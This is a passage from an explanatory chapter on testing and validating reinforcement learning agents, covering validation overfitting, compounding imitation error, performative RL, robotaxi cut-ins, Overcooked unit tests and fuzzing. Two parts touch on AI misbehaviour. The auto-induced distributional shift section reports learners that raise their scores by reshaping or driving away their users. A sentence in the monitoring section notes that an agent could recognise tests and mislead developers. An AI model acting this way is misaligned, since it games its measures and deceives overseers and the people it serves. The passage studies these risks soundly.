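A validation set can also become less reliable with repeated use. As explained earlier, the highest-scoring of twenty equally good robots appears to have an expected return of 83 when the true value is 77. This overestimate grows with the number of candidates. If each validation average has a standard error of 3.5 points and the errors are independent, the highest score among 6,000 equally good robots will be about 90.

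Repeated selection adds a second problem, because each round of scores influences which candidates the developer tries next. Usaratniwart and colleagues openly used repeated selection as a training method. In each round, a search program proposed 60 reward functions, and they trained a policy with each one in a single ordinary environment. They scored every policy on the same 25 validation environments. The best policy became the starting point for the next round, and the search program used all the scores to propose new reward functions. A full search took 100 rounds, with 6,000 policies and 600,000 validation episodes in total.

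The table compares the result with two alternatives: standard training in the one ordinary environment and direct training on all 26. It gives average returns in 100 fresh test environments.

| Task | Ordinary environment only | Search using validation scores | Direct training on all 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 527 | 927 | 907 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,674 | 1,260 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 3,992 | 4,956 |
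| Ant | 2,155 | 2,566 | 2,741 |

The search used only the average return from validation episodes, yet its policies did about as well as those trained directly on the validation environments. So a score alone, if used often enough, can shape a policy much as training data does. This was useful here because performance in the fresh environments improved. But the final validation score was no longer an independent measure of the policy, so the fresh environments were needed to show that the improvement was real.

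Usaratniwart and colleagues reduced overfitting to particular episodes by drawing new random starting positions in every round and by not carrying forward the best policy found so far, which might have scored well by luck. But the 25 combinations of physical properties stayed the same throughout. They acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the gain came from better reward functions and how much from picking the best of many policies.

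The same thing happens more slowly in ordinary development. An engineer adjusts the kitchen robot after a disappointing validation score and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times over a year. A separate test set guards against this only while it has no influence on the robot. If the engineer changes the robot because of a poor test result, the next version needs a new test set.

### Predicting generalisation from the network's weights

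Perhaps a developer could avoid some of this testing by examining the network itself. In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of small agents, measured each agent's average reward on unseen levels, and then trained a separate network to predict that average from the agent's weights. One version of this predictor took the raw weights as input, and another took summary statistics for each layer, such as the variance and the largest value.

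| Game | Correlation using raw weights | Correlation using summary statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Minigrid, a simple maze | 0.941 | 0.885 |
| CoinRun | 0.423 | 0.568 |

Moulin and colleagues trained each Minigrid agent on a single maze to get a wide spread of scores, which made the high correlations easier to achieve. On CoinRun, even the better predictor accounted for only about a third of the variation between agents (0.568² ≈ 0.32). Those agents had trained for just 150,000 steps, so the predictor may partly have measured how much each had learned at all. Still, when Moulin and colleagues rewarded agents during training for a high predicted score, the agents did better on new levels in both games.

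A more basic limit of the method as a safety check is that the predictor learned to reproduce an average reward on levels from the same generator. At best, it saves the developer the work of measuring that average directly. Robots A and B do have different weights, so the method could in principle distinguish them where test scores cannot. But training a predictor on shifts without dogs does not teach it which differences in the weights matter when a dog appears.

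Brown and Young instead make predictions from an agent's training history, using a model fitted to choices in unfamiliar mazes. The model has 57 adjustable numbers shared across 298 agents, and it predicted those choices better than the simpler alternatives they tried. A version fitted only to agents trained on one object also worked for agents trained on two. The method covers behaviour outside training, but only for combinations of colours and shapes that Brown and Young had listed in advance.

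## How deployment changes what the agent meets

The fourth assumption was that deployment leaves the validation distribution unchanged. The dog missing from the simulator lived in the customer's kitchen before the robot arrived, but other situations arise only because the robot is there. Its actions can lead it into states that a human cook would never have reached, and people can change their habits around it. If the developer later retrains it on records from customers' kitchens, those records will already reflect the robot's effects.

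Validation episodes can capture the effects of the robot's own actions, because the policy under test chooses those actions, but they miss changes in people's habits or in later data unless the simulator includes them.

### Small mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

Researchers first studied the effects of an agent's own actions closely in imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert instead of maximising reward. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a developer records what an expert did in each situation, then trains a model, often a neural network, to predict the action from the situation. The model's error rate on recordings not used for training resembles a validation score, but it covers only situations that the expert's skilled actions led to.

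Suppose the kitchen robot copies a cook through a shift of 300 one-second steps, and picks the wrong action in one in 1,000 of the situations that the cook met. If mistakes had no consequences, it would make 0.3 mistakes per shift. Now suppose that any mistake leaves it in a position the cook was never in, such as holding a bowl at a steep tilt. It has never seen anyone recover from that, so all its later actions are wrong too. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, and the expected number of mistakes per shift is

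Σ (1 − 0.999ᵗ) ≈ 41, summing over t from 1 to 300

This growth is called *compounding error*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy with error rate ε on the expert's states can make up to T²ε mistakes in T steps, which is 90 for the robot. In the worst problems, the number of mistakes does grow with the square of T while ε is small, so a shift twice as long can bring four times as many.

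An experiment with the racing game Super Tux Kart demonstrated the effect on a track that floats in space, where a kart can fall off at any point. A simple controller, which steered by a weighted sum of the image's colour values, learnt from a human player's laps. It kept falling off, and training on more laps did not help, because the player's laps were similar and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The simpler program that copied it often got stuck right against an obstacle, a position the expert had never been in.

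Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the missing examples:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let that policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train again, and repeat.

After 15 rounds of about one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track. The method works best when an expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. If one wrong action can ruin the whole episode, the guarantee is no better than before.

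Later work shows that the quadratic limit is too high for some tasks and too low for others. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a network more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. They showed that the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with the length of the task if the total reward stays within a fixed range and the network can represent the expert's policy. In tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not increase with episode length.

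Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved a much worse result for continuous actions, such as steering angles. If the learned policy is smooth and has no randomness, its error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system where disturbances die out on their own. Their proof uses two systems that can't be told apart from the expert's recordings, where the expert's way of controlling one would destabilise the other. The result also applies to reinforcement learning from a fixed set of expert recordings. It describes a worst case, though. Foster and colleagues' walker also had continuous actions, and Simchowitz and colleagues show that sufficiently varied demonstrations prevent the problem when the expert keeps the system stable.

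Compounding error also doesn't explain every failure of robots trained to imitate demonstrations. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied why such robots often do better when they carry out several movements before using a new camera image. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, they report that reducing compounding error on a furniture-assembly task had some effect on the best number of movements between images. That number depended much more on whether the demonstrator had relied on memory, which the robot lacked.

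The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the robot acts for itself. In this respect, average validation reward is a better way to judge an agent, because a robot that tilts a bowl in a validation episode must deal with the tilted bowl for the rest of the episode.

That advantage depends on a simulator that responds correctly. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that simulators that replay recorded traffic stop being interactive once the tested car leaves the recorded path. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded car behind may drive through it. This error belongs to the coverage gap in the earlier equation, because the simulator is wrong about how people already behave.

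### A model in which the environment adapts

The reaction term in that equation covers people who behave differently because of the new policy. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal model of it. They let both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states depend on the deployed policy. Write M(π′) for the environment after everyone has adapted to policy π′. The value of a policy then has two arguments:

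V(π, π′) = the expected return from running π in M(π′)

The first argument of V is the policy being run, and the second is the policy people are used to. Validating a new policy in a simulator that perfectly reproduces today's customers gives V(new, old). Once customers have adapted to the new policy, the developer gets V(new, new). The reaction term is the difference between these two values.

Two definitions follow.

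- A policy π is *performatively optimal* if no policy π′ has a higher V(π′, π′) than V(π, π). Each candidate gets the environment that it would itself bring about.
- A policy π is *performatively stable* if no policy π′ has a higher V(π′, π) than V(π, π). Every candidate gets the environment that π has brought about, so a developer who retrains there has no reason to change anything.

Mandal and colleagues show that these can be different policies, using an example with one state and two actions, a and b. If people are used to a policy that picks a with probability θ, the reward is 0.5 − εθ for a and 0.5 + εθ for b. In the kitchen, a could mean giving way to the partner at the sink and b carrying on. A partner who is used to a robot that often gives way takes advantage of it when it does, but also leaves it more room when it carries on.

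If ε is 0.2 and the robot now in use (the incumbent) gives way a quarter of the time, action a yields a reward of 0.45 and action b yields 0.55. The incumbent therefore averages 0.25 × 0.45 + 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.525 per step. A developer notices that b yields more and tests a robot that always picks b.

| Policy being run | Partners used to the incumbent | Partners used to "always b" |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent (a quarter of the time a) | 0.525 | 0.50 |
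| Always b | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The new robot validates at 0.55, apparently an improvement of 0.025. After its release, partners learn that it never gives way, so θ falls to zero and the robot earns 0.50. The simulator was exact and the developer could have run a billion episodes, so the whole loss of 0.05 comes from partners reacting to the robot, not from sampling error or a coverage gap.

"Always b" is stable because both actions now yield 0.50, so retraining finds nothing better. It is also the only stable policy here, since b yields more than a whenever θ is above zero. A policy that picks a with probability θ eventually gets an average reward of 0.5 + 0.2θ(1 − 2θ), which is highest at θ = 0.25. The incumbent was therefore already optimal, but the developer replaced it on the basis of validation reward.

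The reaction can also raise the robot's reward. A partner who learns where the robot usually stands may work faster around it, and validation then understates the reward the robot will receive after deployment.

### Searching for stable and optimal policies

Many companies deal with changing behaviour by retraining regularly on recent data. Mandal and colleagues prove that a version of this settles on an approximately stable policy if the environment reacts smoothly and weakly to changes in the policy. Their version includes a *regulariser*, a penalty that keeps the policy from concentrating on a few states and actions, and the proof holds only if this penalty is very strong. For ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward sensitivity of only 0.001, with no change in how states follow each other, the penalty's weight must exceed about 7,600. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a penalty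 that large would far outweigh them. Retraining may well settle under weaker penalties, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gave the first method proven to reach an optimal policy with a practical (polynomial) amount of computation. The method compares slightly different policies, each in the environment it produces, and moves towards the better ones. In the kitchen example, suppose the developer is stuck with "always b" and tries giving way 5% of the time. Once partners adjust, the robot's reward rises from 0.50 to 0.509. Ordinary retraining would never find this improvement, because both actions give the same reward until partners adjust.

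The proof again assumes that the reaction to the policy is smooth, that the regulariser is strong enough to outweigh this reaction, and that every state comes up reasonably often. The developer also needs to know how people respond to each trial policy. Without a reliable model of those people, the developer has to release the trial policies and wait to see the response, so the method cannot replace judgement before deployment.

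Other researchers have tried to drop the assumption of a smooth reaction. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) studies a simpler problem, in which a model makes predictions about people and those people respond to the predictions. A single stable model may not exist, and even when one does, finding it can be computationally intractable. But a *mixture*, which picks one of several models at random each time, can always be stable on average.

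That result does not fully carry over to agents that act over many steps. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two kinds of stable mixture. A mixture is *globally stable* if no single replacement policy would earn more, on average, in the environments its members create. It is *locally stable* if no replacement looks better when judged by the states its members already visit. Mandal's algorithm approaches local stability however abruptly the environment reacts. But in one environment he constructs, a mixture is perfectly locally stable, while every possible mixture falls short of global stability by a fixed amount. A developer who looks only for small improvements could therefore find none, even though a quite different policy would do better.

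People also take time to adapt. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models environments that depend on the previous period's environment as well as on the current policy. Suppose that each week, partners of the "always b" robot close half the remaining gap between their old habits and their eventual ones. The robot earns 0.55 at release, 0.525 after one week, which is what the incumbent earned, and 0.5125 after two. A trial that ended after a few days would seem to confirm the validation score.

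Rank and colleagues studied two changes to ordinary retraining. One keeps each policy in use for several periods before retraining, to give the environment time to settle. The other also combines data from those periods instead of using only the latest. In their simulations, the method that combines data reached a stable policy fastest.

### Cut-ins before robotaxis

Self-driving cars offer some evidence about how people behave around a machine that reliably gives way. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) examined 25,906 short recordings made by Waymo's cars on American roads. They looked for cut-ins, in which a human driver changes lanes into the space just ahead of another vehicle, and measured the gap between the two vehicles. The study observed a deployed driving system and did not test reinforcement learning.

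| | Cut-ins before the robotaxi | Cut-ins before human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

The median gap in front of the robotaxi was two metres shorter, but the very shortest gaps were less common. Some of the trained policies discussed earlier also differed in opposite directions at the median and in the tail. It would therefore be too simple to say that drivers cut in more dangerously in front of robotaxis.

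Speed accounts for only part of the difference. The cars that cut in front of the robotaxi were faster, with a median speed of 52 km/h compared with 38 km/h. When Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cases where the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the median gaps were still 7.51 m and 9.25 m.

Alhuraish and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for why drivers cut in close to robotaxis. Drivers may deliberately take advantage of a car that they know will brake, or they may have learnt, without thinking about it, that a short gap in front of this car is safe. The recordings show only how the cars moved, so they can't settle which explanation is right. Alhuraish and colleagues count higher relative speeds as support for deliberate exploitation. But they could calculate a time to collision for only 61 of the 706 robotaxi cut-ins, because that requires the car behind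 to be closing the gap. Most of the drivers who cut in were apparently pulling away, which makes those short gaps less alarming.

The study also has no measurements from before the robotaxis arrived and doesn't follow the same drivers over time, so it can't show that anyone changed their behaviour. The robotaxi itself may produce part of the difference, since it keeps a larger distance from the car ahead and leaves spaces that a human driver would have closed. Roads and traffic may also differ between the two groups. A 2022 field experiment by Soni and colleagues, which Alhuraish and colleagues cite, provides better evidence of adaptation. Its participants accepted smaller gaps around an automated vehicle, and the experimenters attributed this to the vehicle's defensive driving.

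The difference matters for validation even if its cause is unknown. A simulator that copies how people cut in front of each other will give a robotaxi the wrong mix of gaps. The accelerated tests described earlier would have the same error, because they weight each dangerous manoeuvre by how often human drivers make it. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep at least two extra metres of space when a car might cut in. That may be sensible, but if larger spaces encourage cut-ins, the new margin could also change how drivers behave, and someone would have to measure the gaps again.

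### Learners that gain by changing their users

A learning system can also raise its score by changing the people it serves. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. It gives the example of a news recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve by learning what its readers like, or by making its readership more predictable, for instance by driving away people with varied tastes.

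The same thing could happen to the kitchen robot without any retraining. It averages 80 points with trained cooks and 50 with beginners, so with one beginner in ten partners its mean is 77. If the beginners find it unpleasant and stop signing up for its shifts, the robot's mean rises to 80 although it has not improved. If the developer then builds new training and validation sets from recent shifts, neither will include beginners. The next version may become worse with beginners without any drop in its validation score.

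Such a shift isn't always bad. Krueger and colleagues point out that a good collision alarm changes its own data by preventing collisions, as it is meant to.

One study mainly examined when a learner will discover that it can gain by changing its users. Most prediction systems learn only from the immediate result of each prediction, so they cannot learn that changing users now will improve their results later. To find out what reveals this hidden incentive, the researchers built a small game in which an agent's reward depends on its current action and its previous one.

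| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point next round. Cooperating represents giving up reward now to change the users for later gain. The researchers set the agents to maximise only their score in the current round, so the intended behaviour was to defect, and agents trained in the ordinary way nearly always did.

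Adding population-based training changed the result. This method trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learnt to cooperate. Each agent still ignored the future, but by the time the program compared them, earlier cooperation had raised the cooperators' rewards. Cooperation appeared even when the program compared agents after every round, probably because an agent that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated in the previous round.

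A company that keeps whichever version earned the highest average reward from real users last month is making a similar selection by hand. It could favour versions that change their users, even if nobody intended that and each version was trained to consider only immediate results.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, programming its readers to grow more interested in topics they see and to use the service less when it shows them things they dislike. Population-based training raised accuracy faster and also changed the readers faster. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way had changed their readers more than equally accurate ones trained without it. Because the readers' reactions were programmed, the experiment shows that the choice of training method can increase such a shift, but not how large the shift is on a real service.

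Rotating agents through separate copies of the environment meant that no agent stayed to benefit from its own investment. This largely hid the incentive again in the small game, but not in the news simulation.

### Checking the agent after release

Since validation can't fully anticipate people's reactions, some assessment has to continue after release. A *staged release* starts with a few kitchens and adds more if the results are good. This limits the number of people exposed to a bad policy and measures real reactions instead of simulated ones. It works poorly for rare harms. By the rule of three, a pilot of 1,000 shifts without a burn is still consistent with a burn probability of up to 0.3% per shift, and any burn during the pilot injures a real person.

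A pilot can also miss reactions that depend on scale. Drivers have little reason to learn a robotaxi's habits if they meet one a year, but they will learn them quickly if they meet ten a day. As the "always b" robot shows, a pilot has to last long enough for people to adjust.

The developer also needs to know whether conditions have changed since the last assessment. Lu and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company DiDi, developed a method to check this in road tests of self-driving cars. They first convert each recorded scene into a short list of numbers that describes the traffic, the road and the car's own motion. Then they train a classifier to predict which of two periods a scene came from. If the periods are alike, its accuracy will be 50%. Doubling any excess over 50% gives a lower estimate of how far apart the two periods' distributions of scenes are.

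The driving software stayed the same, so that differences would come from the surroundings. Between weeks in the same region, the classifier was right 53.3% of the time, which implies a difference of about 0.07. Between regions in the same week, it was right 66.5% of the time, which implies a difference of 0.33, meaning that some set of scenes was about 33 percentage points more common in one region than in the other. A safety record from one city is therefore a poor guide to another, even for identical software. The method also detected specific changes within a region, such as more U-turns on the test routes and more large vehicles cutting in.

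If the change is moderate, the developer can correct old results by *reweighting* them, much as in importance sampling. Each old episode gets the weight

w = share of such episodes in the new period / share in the old period

Suppose the developer has 100 shifts from last month, 90 with trained cooks and 10 with beginners, and half of this month's partners are beginners. Each beginner shift gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The corrected mean is 65, which is the correct value for this month's partners, and calculating it requires no new shifts. But half of the total weight falls on ten shifts, so the corrected mean is less precise than the original average.

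Lu and colleagues used this approach to estimate how often passengers would have an uncomfortable ride in two later periods. The corrected estimates were within 0.96% and 0.50% of the rates the cars recorded. These are good results, but they concern discomfort, which is much more common than crashes, and they cover changes over a few weeks with the same software.

Reweighting has two further conditions. First, the old data must contain every kind of episode that occurs in the new period. If no dog appeared last month, the formula divides by zero, and the old data can't be reweighted to estimate how the robot performs around dogs. Second, episodes of the same kind must still have the same average outcome. If beginners have learnt to push in front of the robot and now bring its return down to 40, the true mean is 60, but reweighting by type of partner still gives 65. This condition often fails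 when people change their behaviour in response to a policy.

Detecting a change doesn't identify its cause. If drivers cut in front of a self-driving car more often in July, they could be reacting to the car, or the cause could just be holiday traffic. To find out which, a developer can compare, over the same weeks, places that received the new policy with similar places that did not. This works only if people don't carry their new habits from one place to the other.

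The most direct remedy is to run the agent again under current conditions, with new episodes and a simulator updated to match how people now behave. This covers situations missing from the old data, once someone has observed them, though an agent that recognises when it is under test could still mislead the developer. Repeating the comparison between two policies can also miss a mistake. Once partners have adapted to "always b", the old incumbent also earns 0.50 in the updated simulator, so the replacement appears not to have reduced reward. The loss is visible only in comparison with the old logs, in which the incumbent earned 0.525. Reinstating the incumbent would not recover the loss immediately. If partners again closed half the remaining gap to their eventual habits each week, it would earn 0.5125 after one week and about 0.519 after two.

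## Writing tests for edge cases: the Overcooked study

A developer who suspects that a robot will freeze when its partner answers the phone can start an episode with the partner standing still and watch what the robot does, without waiting for a phone call to occur in validation. Knott and colleagues wrote a set of such tests for agents that cook with a partner, and compared the agents' scores with their average validation reward.

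### Unit tests for agents

The idea comes from software engineering. A program can give the right output for almost every input and the wrong one in a few edge cases, so typical inputs rarely expose the fault. Programmers therefore write *unit tests*, each of which pairs a specific input with the output it should produce. For a program that splits a restaurant bill, one test might check what happens when the number of diners is zero. Passing every test doesn't prove the program is correct, because the programmers may not have thought of the input that breaks it.

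Knott and colleagues first tried to measure robustness by having agents play with real people. The players differed so much from each other that the researchers would have needed a huge sample to tell good agents from bad ones. They wrote tests by hand instead, using a three-step process.

1. List unusual situations. Some concern the kitchen, such as a finished soup that nobody has served. Others concern the partner, who might be a beginner or might have stopped playing.
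2. Turn each situation into one or two concrete cases in which a person can easily see what the agent should do, and set a time limit for doing it. Discard any situation with no obvious right action.
3. Train some agents, watch them play, and play with them while behaving oddly. Turn any new weakness into another test.

They also make several versions of each case, with the players and objects in slightly different places. An ordinary program usually needs only one or two tests per situation, but a neural network might pick up a plate from one counter and ignore the same plate on the next counter.

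*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced the game, a simplified version of Overcooked. Two players put three onions in a pot, cook them for 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it, which earns 20 points. A player can move in four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

The suite contains ten kinds of test, in three groups. The table gives one from each.

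| Group | Situation | What the agent must do to pass |
|---|---|---|
| State | The partner already holds a plate, and a pot needs an onion | Fetch the onion |
| Partner | The partner insists on delivering a soup, and the agent is in the way | Move aside |
| Partner, with memory | The partner has stopped playing, and a soup needs delivering | Deliver it |

State tests use situations where the right action is the same whoever the partner is. Some scatter objects over the counters or put the wrong object in the agent's hands. In partner tests, the right action depends on how the partner behaves. A third group also requires memory, because the agent can't tell from a single moment whether its partner has left the keyboard or is about to move.

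Whether an agent passes a test doesn't depend on how many points it earns, so the test in which it must move aside could expose the robot that shoves its partner to serve more soup.

### Partners for training and validation

Each agent learned by playing with a simulated person, and Knott and colleagues built these simulated people in two ways.

The first kind of partner is an imitation model. The study recorded about 30 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and used behaviour cloning to train networks to copy the players. A network's errors can compound until it no longer behaves like a person.

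The second kind is a planner, called a theory-of-mind model because it reasons about what the other player intends. At each step it lists the outstanding tasks, such as putting an onion in a pot, picks one, and chooses a move towards it. Its settings control how many tasks it looks ahead, whether it takes its partner's plans into account, how often it pauses, and how readily it steps aside. Because the planner follows written rules, it behaves sensibly even in kitchens unlike any in the recordings.

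The Overcooked study compared several ways of training an agent. The agent could train with one partner throughout or with a *population*, from which the program drew a partner at random for each episode. The population could consist of imitation models, planners or both. Training episodes could also begin from states sampled from the human recordings, a technique called *diverse starts*.

The researchers had developed the method on existing kitchens, so they designed four new ones to check that it was not tailored to the originals. One has a narrow passage that only one cook can use at a time, and another is a large open room. The third has the objects in the middle, and the fourth has the pots there. They trained every kind of agent with five random seeds and scored each test by the share of 50 rollouts that passed. Validation reward was the average return with 20 partners that the agent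 had not trained with. Ten were imitation models trained on a separate half of the recordings, and ten were planners with different settings.

To check the tests, the researchers ran a planner set to maximum ability. It passed 86% of state tests, 95% of partner tests and 75% of partner tests with memory. They took the high scores as a sign that the tests measure reasonable behaviour. The last score is surprising because the planner has almost no memory. It can only detect that it has been stuck for a while, and then it moves at random. An agent can apparently pass many of the memory tests without working out what its partner is doing.

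### Where reward and test scores disagreed

The main hypothesis was that tests and validation reward would often give different information about the agents. None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65% on the tests. The table summarises the results, averaged over the four kitchens.

| Change in training | Test scores | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse starts | Higher in almost every comparison | Unchanged or lower |
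| 20 imitation models instead of one | Higher | Higher |
| 20 planners instead of one | Mostly unchanged or lower | Mostly unchanged or lower |
| One planner instead of one imitation model | Higher on state tests, but only without diverse starts | Nearly identical |
| Ten of each instead of 20 imitation models | About the same | Higher |

Diverse starts made agents noticeably better in unusual situations, but a developer who looked only at reward would have seen no reason to use them. The full paper reports that reward fell for agents trained with planners, whereas the conference abstract reports that it fell for agents trained with 20 partners instead of one. Diverse starts also lowered some partner scores in the kitchen with central pots.

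Knott and colleagues expected populations to improve robustness, especially to unfamiliar partners. Populations of imitation models did, but populations of planners did not. The researchers suggest that the planners differed so much from each other that the agents couldn't learn to work with them all. Consistent with this, populations with randomly chosen settings did better than those with settings hand-picked for variety. However, enlarging the hand-picked population, up to 500 planners, slowly improved every measure, which is hard to explain if variety was the problem.

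They had also expected training with a mixture of the two kinds of partner to beat training with either kind alone. It beat planners, but on the tests it only matched imitation models. Its validation reward was higher, probably because the validation partners were also a mixture, half imitation models and half planners. The increase came entirely from the kitchen with the narrow passage. The choice of validation partners may have determined which training method looked best.

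Reward and test scores did support the same conclusion about populations of imitation models, as one would expect when a change improves an agent's play across the whole game. Knott and colleagues consider their conclusions about particular training methods preliminary. Their main claim is that the tests provide information that validation reward may not.

### Two partners with similar rewards

The clearest contrast is in the paper's appendix, in a table of scores for the simulated partners themselves. It compares the best imitation model for each kitchen with the planner whose settings best fitted the human recordings.

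| | Imitation model | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Validation reward | 71.8 | 77.7 |
| State tests passed | 21% | 81% |
| Partner tests passed | 45% | 74% |
| Partner tests with memory passed | 29% | 53% |

At 20 points a soup, the planner's team served about 3.9 soups per game and the imitation model's team 3.6. Average reward ranked the two correctly, but a difference of a third of a soup gave no indication that the planner would pass nearly four times as many state tests.

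The comparison somewhat favours the planner, because the same team wrote its rules and the tests, probably with the same idea of sensible play in mind. Also, neither partner was trained by reinforcement learning. The appendix therefore shows how far reward and robustness can diverge, but not how often they diverge among trained agents.

### What a pass rate means

A test measures how an agent behaves once a situation has arisen, and it needs few episodes to do so. If one shift in 500 includes a phone call, a developer would need about 25,000 ordinary shifts to see 50 calls, but only 50 short test episodes. Tests can also cover situations that are missing from the validation distribution, such as the dog.

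The average score gives every test equal weight, however common the situation it tests, so it is not the probability of success in deployment. Suppose a suite has two tests, one with a phone call and one with a stray plate on the counter, and stray plates occur in one shift in five. The stray-plate test still counts for half of the average.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Phone-call test passed | 100% | 0% |
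| Stray-plate test passed | 50% | 100% |
| Average test score | 75% | 50% |
| Shifts with one of these failures | 10% | 0.2% |

Robot A has the better score but fails 50 times as often. To get the last row, the developer multiplies each test's failure rate by the frequency of its situation and adds the results, so they need an estimate of those frequencies from real kitchens. The total still covers only the listed situations. Robot B could also be the worse choice if freezing during a phone call causes burns while mishandling a plate only wastes time.

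A perfect score on one test also leaves some doubt. By the rule of three, an agent that passes 50 out of 50 trials could still have a failure rate of up to 6% in that situation.

The most obvious objection to a test suite is that someone has to imagine a situation before the suite can include it, as with the moved coin in CoinRun. Knott and colleagues reply that a suite is never final and should grow as people find or imagine new failures. They claim that a suite is a major improvement on random rollouts, which test only the edge cases that happen to come up, but not that it can establish perfect robustness.

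A second problem is that the tests leave out ambiguous situations. In the onion test, the partner holds a plate, so the agent should fetch the onion. If the partner's hands were empty, fetching either a plate or an onion could be right, depending on how the partner likes to play. Knott and colleagues found such cases relatively rare in Overcooked, and suggest that future tests could accept any of several reasonable actions. These cases may be much more common in a real kitchen, because people working together often have to figure out which of two sensible plans the other person has in mind.

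The comparison with reward also changes two things at once, because the tests use different situations from the validation episodes and count passes instead of points. The study doesn't separate these effects, so average reward might have shown some of the extra information if validation had begun from the same unusual states.

Finally, if developers train an agent on the tests, a high score may reflect practice on those cases more than general robustness. Knott and colleagues expected their suite to remain useful for some time because agents scored low in the study. They say that once agents routinely score well, researchers should consider how to put more human effort into creating better measures.

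### Searching for dangerous moments

A program can find some test cases without anyone having to think of them. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this for agents that play Super Mario Bros.

The program first finds its own way through a level by depth-first search, backing up and trying different moves whenever Mario dies. Once it reaches the end, it has a successful path and has identified the *boundary states* along it, where Mario can still survive but one wrong move can make death unavoidable. A test replays the path up to a boundary state, hands control to the agent, and checks whether Mario survives the next 40 steps. Further tests start slightly before or after each boundary state, and some of these exposed failures that tests starting at the boundary states did not.

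This solves part of the ambiguity problem. The search found a way to survive from every boundary state, so an agent that dies from one could have survived, and nobody needs to judge whether dying was reasonable.

The researchers tested agents with three different sets of permitted moves. Even after 80,000 training episodes, every agent failed some tests. The agent that could only run fast and jump to the right failed about 10% of the basic boundary tests, while the agent with the largest set of moves failed about 38%. The search took minutes on a laptop, while training took several days on a computing cluster.

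Reward was a fairly good guide to safety here. Across agents, stages of training and test suites, the correlation between average reward and failure rate was −0.7, so agents that earned more usually failed less often. But the researchers measured this reward during the tests, not in ordinary play. There were exceptions. Among the agents with little training, the safest one earned the least.

Boundary search needs a simulator that can return to earlier states and a task that the search can solve. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the search can take a lot of computation when the task is hard and is not guaranteed to find any boundary states.

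Chance events require even more computation, because the program has to repeat each action until it has probably seen every outcome. To have a 90% chance of seeing an outcome, it needs 22 repetitions if the outcome's probability is one in ten, but about 23,000 if it is one in 10,000. In a kitchen, the program must also decide how the partner behaves. It can't just search for the most harmful partner, because one who blocks the serving counter would defeat any agent.

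### Fuzz testing

*Fuzz testing*, or fuzzing, also comes from software engineering. It generates large numbers of varied inputs to try to find some that cause failures. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes the usual version for agents. The program keeps a pool of starting situations and runs the agent in altered copies of them. If the agent fails in a copy, the program adds that copy to a test suite. Some programs also add copies that seem likely to lead to failures, such as those with low returns, to the pool, so that the search moves towards situations the agent handles badly.

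The Super Mario study used fuzzing to vary the successful path. It let agents take over at different points along these varied paths and compared their rewards with those from completing the paths. At the earlier takeover points, only the well-trained agent with the fewest moves earned a higher reward than completing the paths did. Average reward can therefore expose weak agents if the episodes start from a wide enough range of states.

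*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzing methods with random testing. Each method had 12 hours to make an agent fail. The two-legged robot in BipedalWalker fails if it falls over, and the car in the driving simulator CARLA fails if it crashes or doesn't reach its destination in time.

A random change can make a task impossible, such as by putting another car in the tested car's starting position. Kang and colleagues therefore counted a failure only if a second, more reliable agent succeeded in the same situation. Like discarding ambiguous cases, this makes each counted failure more convincing, but it misses weaknesses that both agents share.

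The table shows average results over five runs. The last column gives the number of groups the researchers got when they sorted the failures by how the episode unfolded.

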